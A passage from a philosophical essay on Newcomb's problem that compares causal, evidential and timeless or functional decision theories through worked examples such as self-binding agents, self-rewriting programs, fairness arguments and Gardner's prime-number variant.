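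This is less of a difference than it sounds, because an agent who uses TDT can follow the calculation above and know what the theory recommends in Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky and Soares discuss such an agent, Fiona, who follows their successor to TDT. She is almost certain that she will take one box, and therefore 99% sure that the box is full. She still doesn't take both, because her decision procedure would have to have a different output for her to do so, and in that case the box would probably be empty. Fiona now relies on her diagram, rather than on uncertainty about her choice, to work out what would go along with a different output, although Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge that nobody has a satisfactory general account of how to reason from a logically false supposition.

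A causal decision theorist can also reject the charge of contradiction. When he imagines taking only box B, he imagines a physical act turning out differently. He doesn't imagine a theorem turning out differently. A cosmic ray might strike Andy's hardware at 8:00, so that his reasoning comes to "both" and his finger presses "only box B" all the same. The computation still has one output in that world, and the copy carried it out correctly. Andy's body just failed to follow it. There is nothing contradictory about this, any more than about a broken calculator that shows the wrong product. (Lewis would say that we suppose a small miracle just before the act.)

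That seems to answer the charge as Yudkowsky put it in 2010, which applies only to reliable copies of a computation. Yudkowsky and Soares put it better, describing the causal decision theorist as imagining that the act changes while the output of the decision function stays the same. This is like imagining that a working calculator set to add 6,288 and 1,048 shows 3,159 although the sum is still 7,336. You can imagine that, but you would be imagining a malfunction. Andy is trying to reach a conclusion, not asking what would happen if his hand failed to carry it out. Whatever he concludes, the copy concluded too.

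The causal decision theorist can still insist that an act's value lies in what it would cause, regardless of what led to the act. The two sides disagree about whether Andy is choosing a movement of his hand or the result of his reasoning, and logic alone doesn't settle that.

### Four arguments for imagining it the timeless way

No experiment can directly show which theory is right about the options people reject. Each theory correctly predicts the result of the act that its follower actually performs, provided the follower knows what he is going to do. The theories disagree about what would have happened otherwise. Yudkowsky gives four reasons for preferring the timeless answer:

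1. A timeless agent can test her predictions by trying the other option.
2. She doesn't imagine anything that she can see to be contradictory.
3. She describes herself with the same diagram that she would use for anyone else in her situation.
4. She wins the million.

Joyce's reply to "why aren't you rich?" applies unchanged to the last of these, and the trouble with the second has already come up. The other two are more interesting.

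Bob's diagram worked for a thousand players, but he abandons it when his own turn comes. Yudkowsky asks why Bob should think he is a special case. He adds that scientists can't always treat their own decisions as if they had no causes. For example, doctors who run a clinical trial flip a coin to decide which patients get the new drug, because their own choices might depend on how ill the patients were.

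A causal decision theorist can use this example to support the opposite conclusion. The doctors flip the coin to learn what the drug itself does, apart from whatever led a patient to receive it. Bob is asking about the same kind of fact when he cuts the arrow into his own act. The example shows that decisions have causes, which nobody in this debate denies, but not that Bob should count those causes when he compares his options.

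The argument from testing compares what two agents expect with what they find when they experiment. A timeless agent expects $1,000,000 from taking only box B and $1,000 from taking both boxes. If she takes both once, out of curiosity, she gets the $1,000 she expected. Bob normally takes both and believes that box B alone would bring him nothing. If he takes only box B once, out of curiosity, the Predictor will have foreseen it and he will find $1,000,000. Bob can avoid a false prediction by changing his expectations as soon as he decides to experiment, so that he expects $1,000,000 from box B alone and $1,001,000 from both. Yudkowsky objects that we wouldn't let a physicist switch to a rival theory's prediction on hearing that someone was about to do an unusual experiment.

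Yudkowsky also gives the causal decision theorist's answer. Trying something out of curiosity is still a decision, so the Predictor foresees it. In a proper test, an outside force that the Predictor knows nothing about should press the button. Suppose someone grabs Andy's hand at 8:00 and makes him press one. If he would have chosen "both", the copy took both, and pressing "only box B" leaves him with nothing. If he would have chosen "only box B", pressing "both" gets him $1,001,000. Either way, taking both boxes gets him $1,000 more than taking only box B, as CDT implies.

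A timeless agent would predict the same results. She agrees that if Andy's hand moves without his reasoning causing it, the contents of the box don't depend on how it moves. So CDT passes the test with the outside force, TDT passes the test with curiosity, and neither test shows which theory is right.

Still, the outside force is a strange model for Andy's own choice. Yudkowsky argues that an intervention, in Pearl's sense, divides the world into a system and someone outside who changes it. A diagram of the whole universe would leave nobody outside. Andy is part of the world he is reasoning about, so he can't act on it as a stranger who grabs his hand would. If he arranged for a stranger to grab it, he would first have to decide to, and the copy would have made the same decision.

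### A side bet on box B

Yudkowsky also argues that CDT gives bad advice to people who don't know what they are about to do. Suppose box B was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and Bob gives it a 63% chance of being full now. He can press only one of three buttons, once. The first takes only box B, the second takes both boxes, and the third takes both and bets $100 that box B is full. A winning bet returns $500. Assume a perfect Predictor that leaves box B empty for anyone who will take both boxes, with or without the bet.

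| Button | Value to Bob at 63% | What people who press it get |
|---|---|---|
| Only box B | $630,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Both boxes | $631,000 | $1,000 |
| Both boxes and the bet | $631,215 | $900 |

The bet seems worth making at any probability above 20%, so Bob makes it and loses his $100. His mistake is using the base rate for all players.

He can avoid the mistake by predicting his own choice. Once he notices that he is going to take both boxes, he should lower his probability from 63% to about zero. The bet then looks like a loss of $100, and he presses the second button. He has to notice this before he presses, because he can't withdraw the bet afterwards. Yudkowsky concludes that a causal decision theorist needs to know his decision in advance to choose wisely. A timeless agent doesn't need to, because she compares the amounts she would really get, which are $1,000,000, $1,000 and $900.

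I don't think this is much of a burden on Bob. He prefers both boxes to one at any probability, so before he considers the bet he can work out that he will take both. Joyce's Rachel, who expects an empty box, would never make this bet. The example is a good objection to a version of CDT that sticks to the base rate, and it gives people like Rachel a reason to keep forecasts of their own choices up to date, but not a reason to leave the thousand behind.

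### Predictors that don't make copies

Newcomb's Predictor is usually a good judge of people rather than a machine that copies them. Yudkowsky thinks fairly accurate prediction may be possible without copying. He would be sceptical, but open to persuasion, if he heard of someone who could talk to people for an hour and then predict with 90% accuracy how they would respond to Newcomb's problem. People have strong opinions about the problem, and he doubts that those opinions depend on tiny random events in the brain.

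A Predictor can sometimes reach the same answer as Andy in fewer steps. Yudkowsky recalls the story of the young Gauss, whose teacher told him to add the numbers from 1 to 100. Gauss immediately saw that the answer was 5,050. Similarly, a Predictor might skip parts of Andy's reasoning that provably don't affect his conclusion. Its forecast and Andy's choice would then have to agree, so they can share one output node, and the timeless calculation is the same as before.

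In other cases the Predictor can be confident, but not certain, that a detail doesn't matter. Suppose the real Andy will choose in a room with green walls. The Predictor runs a million simulated Andys in rooms of every colour except green, and 999 out of every 1,000 take only box B. The Predictor can then be about 99.9% confident that the real Andy will do the same. Even if Andy knows that the colour matters in some way, he can't make use of it, because an Andy in a red room will think "it's red, so I'd better take only box B", and an Andy in a blue room will think the same about blue.

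This works only if Andy doesn't know that green is the special colour. If he did, he could reason differently in the green room than in the others, and the simulations would be a poor guide to his choice. It might also fail if Andy were so undecided that the slightest disturbance could tip him either way. The Predictor might then find 70% of the simulated Andys taking one box and 30% taking two, for reasons unrelated to the problem.

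When the forecast is good but fallible, Yudkowsky draws an arrow from the output of Andy's reasoning to the forecast and attaches a probability that the forecast is correct. He can no longer put the forecast under the same node as Andy's reasoning, and if he left the two unconnected, Andy's choice would be no evidence about the box. Yudkowsky and Soares calculate the expected values for a Predictor that is right 99% of the time. If Fiona's procedure outputs "one box", the box is 99% likely to be full, and the expected value is $990,000. If it outputs "both", the box is 1% likely to be full, and the expected value is $11,000.

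A much weaker connection is enough to justify taking only box B. Suppose the Predictor's method follows Andy's reasoning perfectly with probability *c*, and otherwise the box is full or empty for reasons unrelated to him. Changing his output from "both" to "only box B" gains him *c* × $1,000,000 on average and costs him $1,000, so he should take one box whenever *c* is greater than 0.001. With such a Predictor, the accuracies for one-boxers and two-boxers add up to 1 + *c*, so their sum must exceed 1.001, the same threshold that the simple averages gave for Newcomb's problem.

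But a Predictor can pass the accuracy threshold even when *c* is zero, like the one that goes by your place of birth. To know whether you have any timeless control, you need to know why the Predictor is accurate, which you can't learn from a record of its successes.

Yudkowsky's arrow is supposed to represent the difference. He argues that changing how Andy reasons would change the Predictor's forecast, but changing the forecast wouldn't change how Andy reasons, so the arrow should run from Andy's reasoning to the forecast. He nevertheless calls this argument "somewhat ad-hoc". He thinks the deeper trouble is that causal diagrams aren't suited to relations between pieces of mathematics. In a chain of causes, knowing the first event usually leaves you unsure about the third, but in a chain of implications, knowing the first statement settles the third. He would give up the arrow if it ever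 led an agent to take seriously a world she could see was inconsistent.

The case for timeless control is strongest for exact copies and provable shortcuts, because there the forecast can't differ from the choice unless something breaks. When the Predictor is a shrewd judge of character, timeless control requires that she would have made a different forecast if your reasoning had been going to lead you to a different choice. That is plausible if she predicts by thinking through the problem as you would, but much less plausible if she relies only on knowing that you teach philosophy.

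### Who does the controlling?

If something at 8:00 controls what went into the box earlier, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith would say it is Andy. He imagines two perfect copies of a deterministic program, in identical rooms a great distance apart, each with a whiteboard. If you are one of them and want certain words to appear on the other's board, you only have to write them on your own. He finds this very strange, but thinks it is a real kind of control and that it can extend to the past.

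Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, replied that the case seems strange because Carlsmith takes "you" to mean one of the two bodies. Soares thinks that as long as both copies have had exactly the same experiences, there is no further fact about which of them is you. On his view, you are in both rooms, so it isn't strange that both boards have your words on them.

Exact copies are rare, however, and most predictors consider much less than a whole mind. Someone may correctly predict that you will take one box without knowing what you would draw on a whiteboard. According to Soares, such a person has reasoned correctly about your decision procedure, and that procedure controls her forecast. Similarly, two strangers playing a simple game may make the same move because they each do the same calculation, which controls both moves even though neither player controls the other.

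Carlsmith accepted that this was a coherent way to talk. He suspected that the disagreement was partly about words, and said the idea would keep feeling magical to him because he identifies with his whole self.

Soares's wording fits the diagram better. The arrows to Andy's choice and the copy's choice both come from the output node, and no arrow connects the two choices. If Andy controlled the copy just because they are bound to agree, the copy would control Andy for the same reason, and control doesn't normally run both ways. Soares's wording also fits the Predictor with the coloured rooms, which never simulates Andy exactly as he is at 8:00 but does simulate the part of his reasoning that matters.

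If Andy's procedure controls the box, he may wonder why he should feel that anything is up to him. Soares's answer depends on the person. He says that his own procedure for such problems is settled, so it guides him more than he guides it. Someone who is still torn between one box and two brings much more of himself to the decision, including his temperament and the arguments he happens to have heard. In that case, Soares sees little difference between saying that the person decides and saying that his procedure does. In either case, Andy's procedure reaches its conclusion through his thinking about the problem, so he can't skip the thinking and leave the decision to the procedure.

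Soares also limits how far back this control can go. A procedure can affect only what comes after a point where it runs, or where someone reasons accurately about it. Andy's decision at 8:00 can therefore affect what happens once the copy begins to deliberate. It cannot affect the experimenters' reasons for choosing him, or anything else that was settled before anyone copied him or thought about what he would do.

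## An agent who can rewrite itself between the scan and the choice

In the original puzzle, the Predictor studies you, fills the box or leaves it empty, and then lets you choose. A sceptic may suspect that one-boxing seems attractive only because people imagine themselves before the Predictor decides whether to fill the box, when they still have ordinary control over its contents. You can test this suspicion by changing the order of events and letting the agent alter itself between the scan and the choice.

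### Binding yourself before the scan

Yudkowsky imagines that humans have evolved the ability to make resolutions they cannot reconsider, so that they can stick to diets. Suppose you have this ability, and you learn at 7:00 that the Predictor will scan your brain at 8:00, fill box B or leave it empty at 9:00, and then offer you the boxes. If you resolve at once to take only box B, the scan will reveal your resolution and the Predictor will put the million in the box.

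CDT, EDT and TDT all recommend making the resolution. A causal agent may wish at 9:00 that he could take the other thousand too, but he will be glad that he bound himself. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* points out that a program that can edit its own code can easily bind itself in the same way.

### One rewrite and two scans

Arbital's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers*, an online defence of TDT and its relatives, varies the time of the scan. A program that follows CDT becomes able to rewrite itself at 7:00. The Predictor makes its forecast at 9:00 from a scan taken at either 8:00 or 6:00. The forecast is equally accurate either way, because the Predictor can work out from the 6:00 scan how the program will rewrite itself an hour later.

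At 7:00 the program compares two versions of itself, one that will take only box B and one that will take both. As before, *q* is the probability that box B will be full, when the agent's decision has no effect on it:

| New version | Value under CDT, scan at 8:00 | Value under CDT, scan at 6:00 | What such agents collect in either case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes only box B | $1,000,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
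| Takes both boxes | $1,000 | *q* × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $1,000 |

If the Predictor hasn't scanned the program yet, the rewrite will affect what the Predictor sees, so the program makes itself a one-boxer. If the scan has already happened, nothing the program does at 7:00 can change it, so the program makes itself a two-boxer. The Predictor foresees this second rewrite and leaves the box empty.

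CDT's verdict depends on whether the Predictor gathered its information before or after the rewrite. It doesn't depend on whether the box has been filled, since box B is still unfilled at 7:00 in both cases.

A causal agent would turn itself into a program that Arbital calls "Son-of-CDT." This program reasons like a timeless agent about predictions that rest on information from after 7:00, and like a causal agent about the rest. The same cutoff applies to copies of it. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. Son-of-CDT would cooperate with a copy made of it after 7:00 and betray one made before 7:00, even if the earlier copy had rewritten itself in exactly the same way.

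Arbital objects that this is a strange rule for a rational agent to end up with. It compares the rule to a principle of following the evidence about everything except what Fred from accounting says, which you must simply believe. A causal decision theorist can reply that the date isn't arbitrary, because the agent could influence only scans made after it. But he has to accept that an agent who follows his advice after a 6:00 scan gives up a million dollars that other agents collect from the same Predictor.

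### Paying for a guard and paying him to leave

A causal agent without access to his own code could hire someone to force him to take only one box. In Arbital's example, he pays an assistant $100 before the scan to stand beside him and threaten to shoot him if he takes both boxes. He would pay $100,000 if he had to. Once the boxes are in front of him, he unexpectedly gets the chance to send the assistant away for another $100. He accepts, because he can then take the extra $1,000, which leaves him $900 better off whatever box B holds.

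The Predictor foresaw this too, so box B is empty. The agent ends up with $1,000 minus $200, or $800. He would have had $1,000 if he had never hired anyone, and a timeless agent gets $1,000,000 without a guard.

An agent is *dynamically inconsistent* if it wants one thing now for a later time and will predictably want something else when that time comes, without having learned anything that would justify the change. In a well-known example from economics, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a 33/34 chance of $2,500, but also prefer a 33% chance of $2,500 to a 34% chance of $2,400. Yudkowsky turns these preferences into a game. At noon, a die roll gives you a 34% chance of staying in. If you stay in, a switch determines whether you get the certain $2,400 or the gamble on $2,500. Before noon you would pay a penny to set the switch to the gamble, and just after noon, if you were still in,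 you would pay another penny to set it back.

The causal agent can deny that he is like this. At every moment he prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000 and $1,000 to nothing. He hired the guard to influence the Predictor, and dismissed the guard when that purpose no longer applied. The two decisions have different effects, so he need not make them the same way.

Yudkowsky answers that the outcome matters, not when the decision was made, since someone who decided yesterday to take one box and someone who decides on the spot both get the million. But he concedes that this comes close to assuming the point in dispute. A causal decision theorist thinks that only the first person brought about her million, and that this difference matters a great deal.

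The guard example also depends on the offer to remove the guard being a surprise. If the agent had known about it at 7:00, he would have paid for a guard whom nobody could remove. So the example shows that a careful causal agent needs warning and may have to pay for protection against himself, while a timeless agent needs neither. It doesn't show that a careful causal agent must waste his money.

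### Filling the boxes first

In all these cases, the Predictor fills box B after the scan. Suppose instead that the money is placed before the scan. At 6:00, a coin toss decides whether $1,000,000 goes into a red box or a blue one. The other box stays empty, and both are closed. At 8:00, the Predictor scans you. It gives you the full box if it expects you to take only the closed box, and the empty one if it expects you to take the open box as well. You choose at 9:00.

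If the Predictor is right 90% of the time, 100 one-boxers and 100 two-boxers can expect these results:

| | 100 one-boxers | 100 two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Times the red box is full | 50 | 50 |
| Times the box they receive is full | 90 | 10 |
| Average winnings | $900,000 | $101,000 |

The winnings are the same as in Newcomb's problem with a Predictor of that accuracy. But the coin settled what the red and blue boxes hold before the Predictor looked at anyone, so nobody's way of deciding affects the contents. The forecast affects only which box each person receives.

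A causal agent who could rewrite himself at 7:00 would make himself a one-boxer because, although both boxes already have their final contents, he can still cause the Predictor to give him the full one. So ordinary control doesn't require an unfilled box, and having an unfilled box didn't give the causal agent any control after the 6:00 scan. If he is still a causal agent at 9:00, with a box in front of him, he takes the thousand as well. A timeless agent takes only the closed box, because which box she received depended on the forecast, and the forecast depended on her decision procedure.

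It is easy to mistake this for control over the coin. Suppose your box is red. Of the people who receive a red box, 90% of the one-boxers find it full and only 10% of the two-boxers do, so your choice now seems to bear on how the coin landed. But this pattern comes from the way the Predictor hands out the boxes. If your procedure had been going to yield "both", the coin would have landed the same way and you would probably be looking at the blue box. (This assumes that you would reason in the same way about either colour.)

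Arbital describes a case with a similar structure in which it is better not to pay. An honest sender who is good at predicting people writes to the owner of an apartment building that either the building has termites, which would cost about $1,000,000 to fix, or the sender predicted that the owner would send him $1,000, but not both. An evidential agent pays, because paying would be evidence that the building has no termites.

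Suppose 10% of buildings have termites and the sender's predictions are perfect. Owners who would pay get the letter only if their building has no termites, and owners who would refuse get it only if it does. Both groups have termites 10% of the time, but the payers also lose $1,000 in the 90% of cases without termites, or $900 on average. How you decide affects whether you get the letter, just as it affects which box you get, but the letter is worth nothing. A timeless agent therefore refuses to pay for good news about termites, but gives up $1,000 to be someone who gets the full box.

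### Gloria and Reena

The rewriting program illustrates what Yudkowsky calls *reflective inconsistency*. A way of deciding is reflectively inconsistent if an agent who uses it wishes she used a different one. He doesn't think this always shows that the agent is irrational. Suppose a powerful being will kill your daughter unless you choose between two boxes by alphabetical order. It can read your thoughts, so taking box A in order to save her won't work. You would want to rewrite yourself to choose alphabetically, but this wouldn't show that choosing alphabetically is a good way to make decisions in general.

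To set such cases aside, he calls a problem *decision-determined* if the mechanism that fixes your payoff uses nothing about you except what you decide, or are going to decide, in the choices the problem presents. The problem with the alphabetical rule doesn't qualify, because the being also cares how you reach your decision. Newcomb's problem qualifies because its mechanism uses only your decision, first when the Predictor forecasts it and again when you take the boxes.

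Nozick's original version doesn't quite qualify, because his Predictor also leaves the box empty for anyone it expects to decide by flipping a coin. Yudkowsky drops this rule and assumes the Predictor can foresee coin flips.

Past results can't show that a problem is decision-determined. Suppose everyone who chose vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who chose vaccine B was ill for a month. Perhaps only people with a certain gene have ever chosen B, and it would make anyone without the gene ill for just a day. People who made the same choice have always had the same result, but the result also depends on the gene, so someone who knows she lacks it should choose B.

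Gloria is an agent who always makes the decision with the highest payoff in a decision-determined problem if she knows how the problem works. In Newcomb's problem, she works out that people who decide to take one box earn more on average, so she takes one. She doesn't need advance warning, because when she faces the choice she does what a causal agent would have committed himself to beforehand. She also doesn't have to believe that she physically affects the box. Yudkowsky says she could be a short computer program that reads a description of the problem and picks the decision with the highest payoff.

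Nobody can consistently do better than Gloria on these problems, but that follows from the way Yudkowsky defined her. A causal agent has the same advantage on a narrower class of problems, which he calls *action-determined*, where the payoff depends only on what the agent has done. Gloria and the causal agent make the same choices there, but they differ when someone else responds to a decision before the agent has acted on it.

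Yudkowsky argues that a causal agent who thought ahead would want to become Gloria. Reena is a causal agent who can make firm resolutions. She expects to face some problem of this kind but doesn't know which, so she resolves to do whatever Gloria would do. According to Yudkowsky, this turns her completely into Gloria.

If Reena reasons causally when she makes the resolution, she has a reason to copy Gloria only when the Predictor will gather its information afterwards. If the Predictor scanned her yesterday, she would resolve to take both boxes, whereas Gloria would take one. The argument from what causal agents would like to become therefore supports one-boxing when the scan comes after the resolution, but it doesn't support the timeless claim about a scan that has already happened.

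### Why Rachel isn't rich

In Joyce's version of the problem, a rich psychologist stops you on a Monday and offers you a thousand-dollar bill. He says that on Friday he put $1,000,000 in your bank account if he expected you to refuse the bill. The scan has already happened when Joyce's two characters, Irene and Rachel, make their choices. Irene refuses the bill and is rich, while Rachel takes it.

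Joyce adds that whichever type the psychologist took Rachel for on Friday, there is "nothing she can do now to alter her type". Arbital replies that Rachel's reasoning is settling her type at that moment. She is the type who takes the money only because her reasoning will lead her to take it, and it will do so partly because she thinks she can't influence her type. If she reasoned as Irene does, she would be Irene's type.

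Rachel's "type" can mean either what the psychologist expected on Friday or what she will choose on Monday. Arbital is right that she is still settling her choice, so she can't treat it like a gene. But Joyce's argument concerns what the psychologist expected. Rachel can agree that she is deciding what to do and still deny that this gives her any control over Friday's deposit. Arbital's rejoinder removes one bad reason for taking the bill, that she couldn't do anything else, but it doesn't answer the two-boxers' main argument.

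When Rachel wishes she were Irene's type, she wishes she had already been the refusing type on Friday, not that she could become it now. If someone had offered her a pill on Thursday that would make her refuse the bill, then as a causal agent she would have paid up to $999,000 for it. On Sunday she wouldn't take it even for free, because she would expect it to cost her $1,000 and leave her account unchanged. Someone can wish for a past advantage without thinking it would be worth imitating the people who had it.

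*Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* answers, "Just do the act you envy." This advice is persuasive if refusing the $1,000 would make Rachel as rich as Irene, but Rachel thinks it would only make her $1,000 poorer. Her envy makes it natural to ask whether she is right, but it can't answer that question.

One could avoid the dispute by saying that Rachel really decided before Friday. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, attributes this view to the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, who holds that thinking about the problem later only reveals a view you already had. One-boxing would then have an ordinary causal connection with the money. Neal objects that people can reconsider a question and reach a different conclusion. He insists that the Predictor must leave you plenty of time to think after it fills the box, because earlier thinking might influence the forecast. The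 timeless claim doesn't require the decision to come before Friday, since it concerns what your reasoning yields, whenever you carry it out.

Neal defends CDT by asking how a Predictor could work. He argues that a realistic one would rely on statistical patterns in what it could learn about people, and that you should then take both boxes. But a nearly perfect one would have to simulate your thoughts. Since you couldn't tell whether you were the simulation, even CDT would recommend taking one box, much as it might for Andy.

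This covers many cases, but not all of them. A friend may try to follow your reasoning but do so only roughly, and often get it wrong, without creating another mind that you might be. A timeless agent would still take one box, since she needs only a little more than a 0.1% chance that the forecast follows her reasoning. Rachel and Irene could therefore still disagree about such cases.

### Is the game fair?

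Causal decision theorists often say that the Predictor rewards irrational people, so it is no surprise if rational people do badly in such a game. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who helped develop CDT, drew this moral in 1978. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, thinks the charge can be misleading, for much the same reason as Yudkowsky, because the Predictor rewards people for the choice it expects them to make, not for being irrational. A two-boxer who thinks one-boxing is irrational should accept that rational agents end up poorer in this problem.

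Greene excludes problems in which the reward depends directly on which decision theory an agent follows. If a demon killed everyone who used CDT, we would learn nothing from their deaths about how well CDT works. He compares this with a drug trial in which someone poisons every patient who receives the drug. If those patients did worse than the placebo group, that wouldn't show that the drug was useless.

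A two-boxer can propose a stricter standard, under which a fair problem judges people only by what they have done, not by what others expect them to do. But people often act on what they expect of each other, such as when a driver decides whether to trust a stranded hitchhiker. Yudkowsky argues that our faces and voices partly reveal what we will do, so a theory of choice should be able to handle cases where others can partly predict us. He thinks CDT calculates wrongly even if a Predictor's forecast depends on your decision to a degree of only 0.0001.

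A dependence this slight wouldn't change the right answer in Newcomb's problem. It would be worth 0.0001 × $1,000,000, or $100, to a one-boxer, which is less than the $1,000 she gives up. Gloria would still take both boxes, though she would expect one-boxing to lose her $900, while a causal agent would expect it to lose $1,000. The difference would matter if the choice were close, or if the agent could choose any amount along a scale.

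Timeless agents can also complain of unfair treatment. In an example from Arbital, a being would have bombed an orphanage two days ago if the timeless way of deciding led to picking up a certain $20 bill. It has no such plan for causal agents. A causal agent picks up the bill and thinks the game treats everyone alike, since picking it up causes no harm. A timeless agent leaves it and thinks the game discriminates against her. Under each theory, a problem's fairness depends only on the connections that theory recognises.

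For this reason, Gloria's success can't show which theory is right. Yudkowsky writes that he hasn't shown CDT to be irrational, only that a causal agent who faces a decision-determined problem will wish he were Gloria. But the fairness argument does show that a two-boxer can't dismiss the one-boxers' winnings as a reward for thinking in a particular way.

### Testing acts and testing theories

Greene suggests that the two sides are thinking of different experiments. In one, you hold the forecast fixed and vary the act, and people who take both boxes get $1,000 more. In the other, you give people different decision theories before the Predictor examines them, and those given a theory that recommends one-boxing get about $1,000,000, while the others get about $1,000. Both results follow from the description of the problem, and both experiments measure causes and effects.

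Greene favours the second experiment as a test of rationality. He finds it odd to say that, among people with the same goals and abilities, accurate beliefs and equal luck, some do worse because they are more rational. He calls theories "success-first" if they are built on the idea that being more rational shouldn't make such people do worse.

A two-boxer can accept both results and say that the first is about which act to choose and the second is about which theory it would be useful to have. *Does dissolving Newcomb's Paradox matter*, a post from December 2025, argues along these lines that it makes no sense to look for one theory that does best at two different goals. The drawback is that, by the two-boxer's theory of rational choice, people should then stop following that theory whenever a scan is coming.

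Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers often claim one theory outperforms another without saying what they mean by good performance. He proposes measuring how a population would fare if somebody made all its members follow a given theory, perhaps through education. This is close to Greene's second experiment, and it makes timing important again. If everyone learned to one-box before the scans, their boxes would be full, but if an unforeseen campaign taught them afterwards, each would lose $1,000.

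Greene discusses three earlier success-first theories that had trouble with the same point. David Gauthier held that you should carry out a plan if it was the best plan at some earlier time, but he didn't say which time, and the best plan changes from taking one box to taking both once the forecast is made. Edward McClennen tied the plan to a resolution you actually made, which doesn't help if you first hear of the game when the boxes are in front of you.

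Christopher Meacham asked instead what you would have bound yourself to do given your initial beliefs, before you had any evidence. This covers people who had no warning. But Greene points out that, on a causal reading, you would have to consider how likely it was that you came before the forecast. If the probability was less than about 0.001, then under the theory you should take both boxes. Such a probability seems hard to estimate without evidence. Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this difficulty, because it doesn't rely on causes or dates.

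The difference is clearest if the Predictor made its forecast before you were born. Greene says that no theory you adopt could then have caused the forecast, so an experiment on such cases would test whatever produced you rather than how well you decide. If an experimenter gave newborn children decision theories at random, and the Predictor hadn't foreseen who would get which, the two-boxers would be $1,000 richer on average. Yudkowsky can't defend one-boxing in this case by pointing to the benefits of adopting his theory. He has to argue that a forecast made before you existed still depended on your reasoning, if the forecaster correctly worked out how that reasoning would end.

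## A box whose contents depend on whether a number is prime

Unlike a forecast made before you were born, a fact of arithmetic could not have been different. In a 1974 version of Newcomb's problem, the prize depends on such a fact. Box A holds $1,000 as usual, but box B is now transparent and holds a slip of paper with a large whole number on it. If the number is prime, meaning that only 1 and itself divide it evenly, you win $1,000,000. If it is composite, meaning the product of two smaller numbers, you get nothing from box B. You have no calculator and can't tell which it is. The Predictor wrote down a prime if it expected you to take only box B, and a composite number if it expected you to take both boxes.

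Yudkowsky takes this version from Martin Gardner, who wrote a column on recreational mathematics for Scientific American. Gardner thought it obvious that you can't "by the act of will make the large number change" from prime to composite. The idea seems to have come from Newcomb himself. Gardner's *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, a column of March 1974 that consists mostly of a letter from Nozick, reports that Newcomb thought the number would make trouble for believers in backward causation. It is hard enough to believe that a choice today put money in a box last week, and harder still to believe that it made a number prime. (Nozick had also read 148 letters from readers who tried to resolve the original paradox. Of these, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two.)

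### Your decision is fixed too

Gardner chose whether a number is prime as an example of something completely fixed. Yudkowsky agrees that nobody can change it, but argues that your decision is fixed in the same way. A primality test is a computation that has only one output for any given number. Your decision procedure, faced with these two boxes, is also a computation with only one output, so you can't change your decision either, in the sense of making it differ from what it is.

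As with the lamp at 7:02, something can be fixed and still be within your control. But it doesn't follow that you control which numbers are prime. Yudkowsky treats control as a relation between two parts of the world, and he thinks that changing something isn't enough to control it. When an egg falls and breaks, the ground changes the egg but doesn't control it. Something that would turn out the same whatever happened around it can't be controlled, and whether a number is prime is surely like that. You lack control over primes because they don't depend on what you decide, not because they never change.

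### Which number it is, and whether it is prime

Whether the number on the slip is prime might depend on your choice in two ways. Your choice might determine which number is on the slip, or it might determine whether that number is prime. The timeless claim requires only the first kind of dependence.

Suppose the Predictor has two slips of paper, one with the number 1033, which is prime, and one with 1037, which is 17 × 61. If your procedure outputs "one box", the Predictor puts 1033 in the box, and if it outputs "both", 1037. Whichever it outputs, 1033 is prime and 1037 is not. In the same way, when you order in a restaurant, you determine which dish the waiter brings but not which dishes contain nuts.

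Nozick had already pointed out in Gardner's column that someone who believes in backward causation can say that your choice affects what the Predictor wrote without saying that it affects whether that number is prime. A timeless agent can make the same distinction without appealing to backward causation, by saying that what the Predictor wrote depends on her decision procedure but whether the number is prime does not.

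The distinction is easy to miss because you can see the number. Suppose the number on the slip is 1033 and you wonder what would happen if you took both boxes. You might imagine either that the slip would have had a different number on it or that 1033 would turn out to be composite. A timeless agent imagines a different number on the slip, even though she can see 1033. Whether she may set aside what she sees is a separate question, which is easier to examine when the box holds money. An evidential agent takes the slip as given and treats her choice as evidence about whether 1033 is prime.

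In Gardner's version, this doesn't change what they do. If the Predictor is right 99.9% of the time, both agents value box B alone at $999,000 and the two boxes together at $2,000, so they take only box B. A causal agent takes both boxes, since he can't affect the slip or whether the number is prime.

### The same number in a lottery

Yudkowsky's *The Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2013) adds a lottery that separates the two ways of imagining the alternative. The slip in box B has the number 1033 on it. The lottery has already drawn a number at random, which also happens to be 1033. It pays you $2,000,000 if its number is composite and nothing if it is prime, regardless of which boxes you take.

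You have played both games a few thousand times before the numbers match, so the match isn't suspicious. The Predictor knew the lottery number when it made its prediction, and it is right 99.9% of the time, including when the numbers match. You have two minutes to decide, and a trolley will run you over if you try to factor the number.

If 1033 is prime, you win the Predictor's million and lose the lottery. If it is composite, you win the lottery's two million and lose the Predictor's prize. An evidential agent asks how likely each is, given her choice:

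Only box B: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + 0.001 × $2,000,000 = $1,001,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.999 × $2,000,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 = $2,000,000

She takes both, because doing so would be excellent evidence that 1033 is composite.

A causal agent gives 1033 some probability of being prime, and his choice doesn't affect that probability. Whatever it is, he expects the same amount from the Predictor and the lottery whether he takes one box or two. Taking both boxes adds $1,000, so he also takes both.

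An agent who follows FDT supposes in turn that her decision procedure has each possible output. The number on the slip depends on that output, but the lottery draw doesn't. If *s* is the probability that the lottery draws a composite number, the values are:

Only box B: 0.999 × $1,000,000 + *s* × $2,000,000

Both boxes: $1,000 + 0.001 × $1,000,000 + *s* × $2,000,000

The lottery adds the same amount to each option, so taking only box B is worth $997,000 more. *Nate Soares on the Ultimate Newcomb's Problem* (2021) explains the reasoning in words. Your decision bears on whether the two numbers match, but not on whether the lottery pays. On this view, the evidential agent goes wrong by holding the match fixed. If she had been going to choose differently, the Predictor would have written a different number, but the lottery would still have drawn 1033.

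CDT and EDT rarely agree with each other and disagree with FDT. Someone who dislikes both older theories can often get the answers she wants by using EDT for one problem and CDT for another. That doesn't work here if she thinks the right answer is to take one box, because neither theory recommends it.

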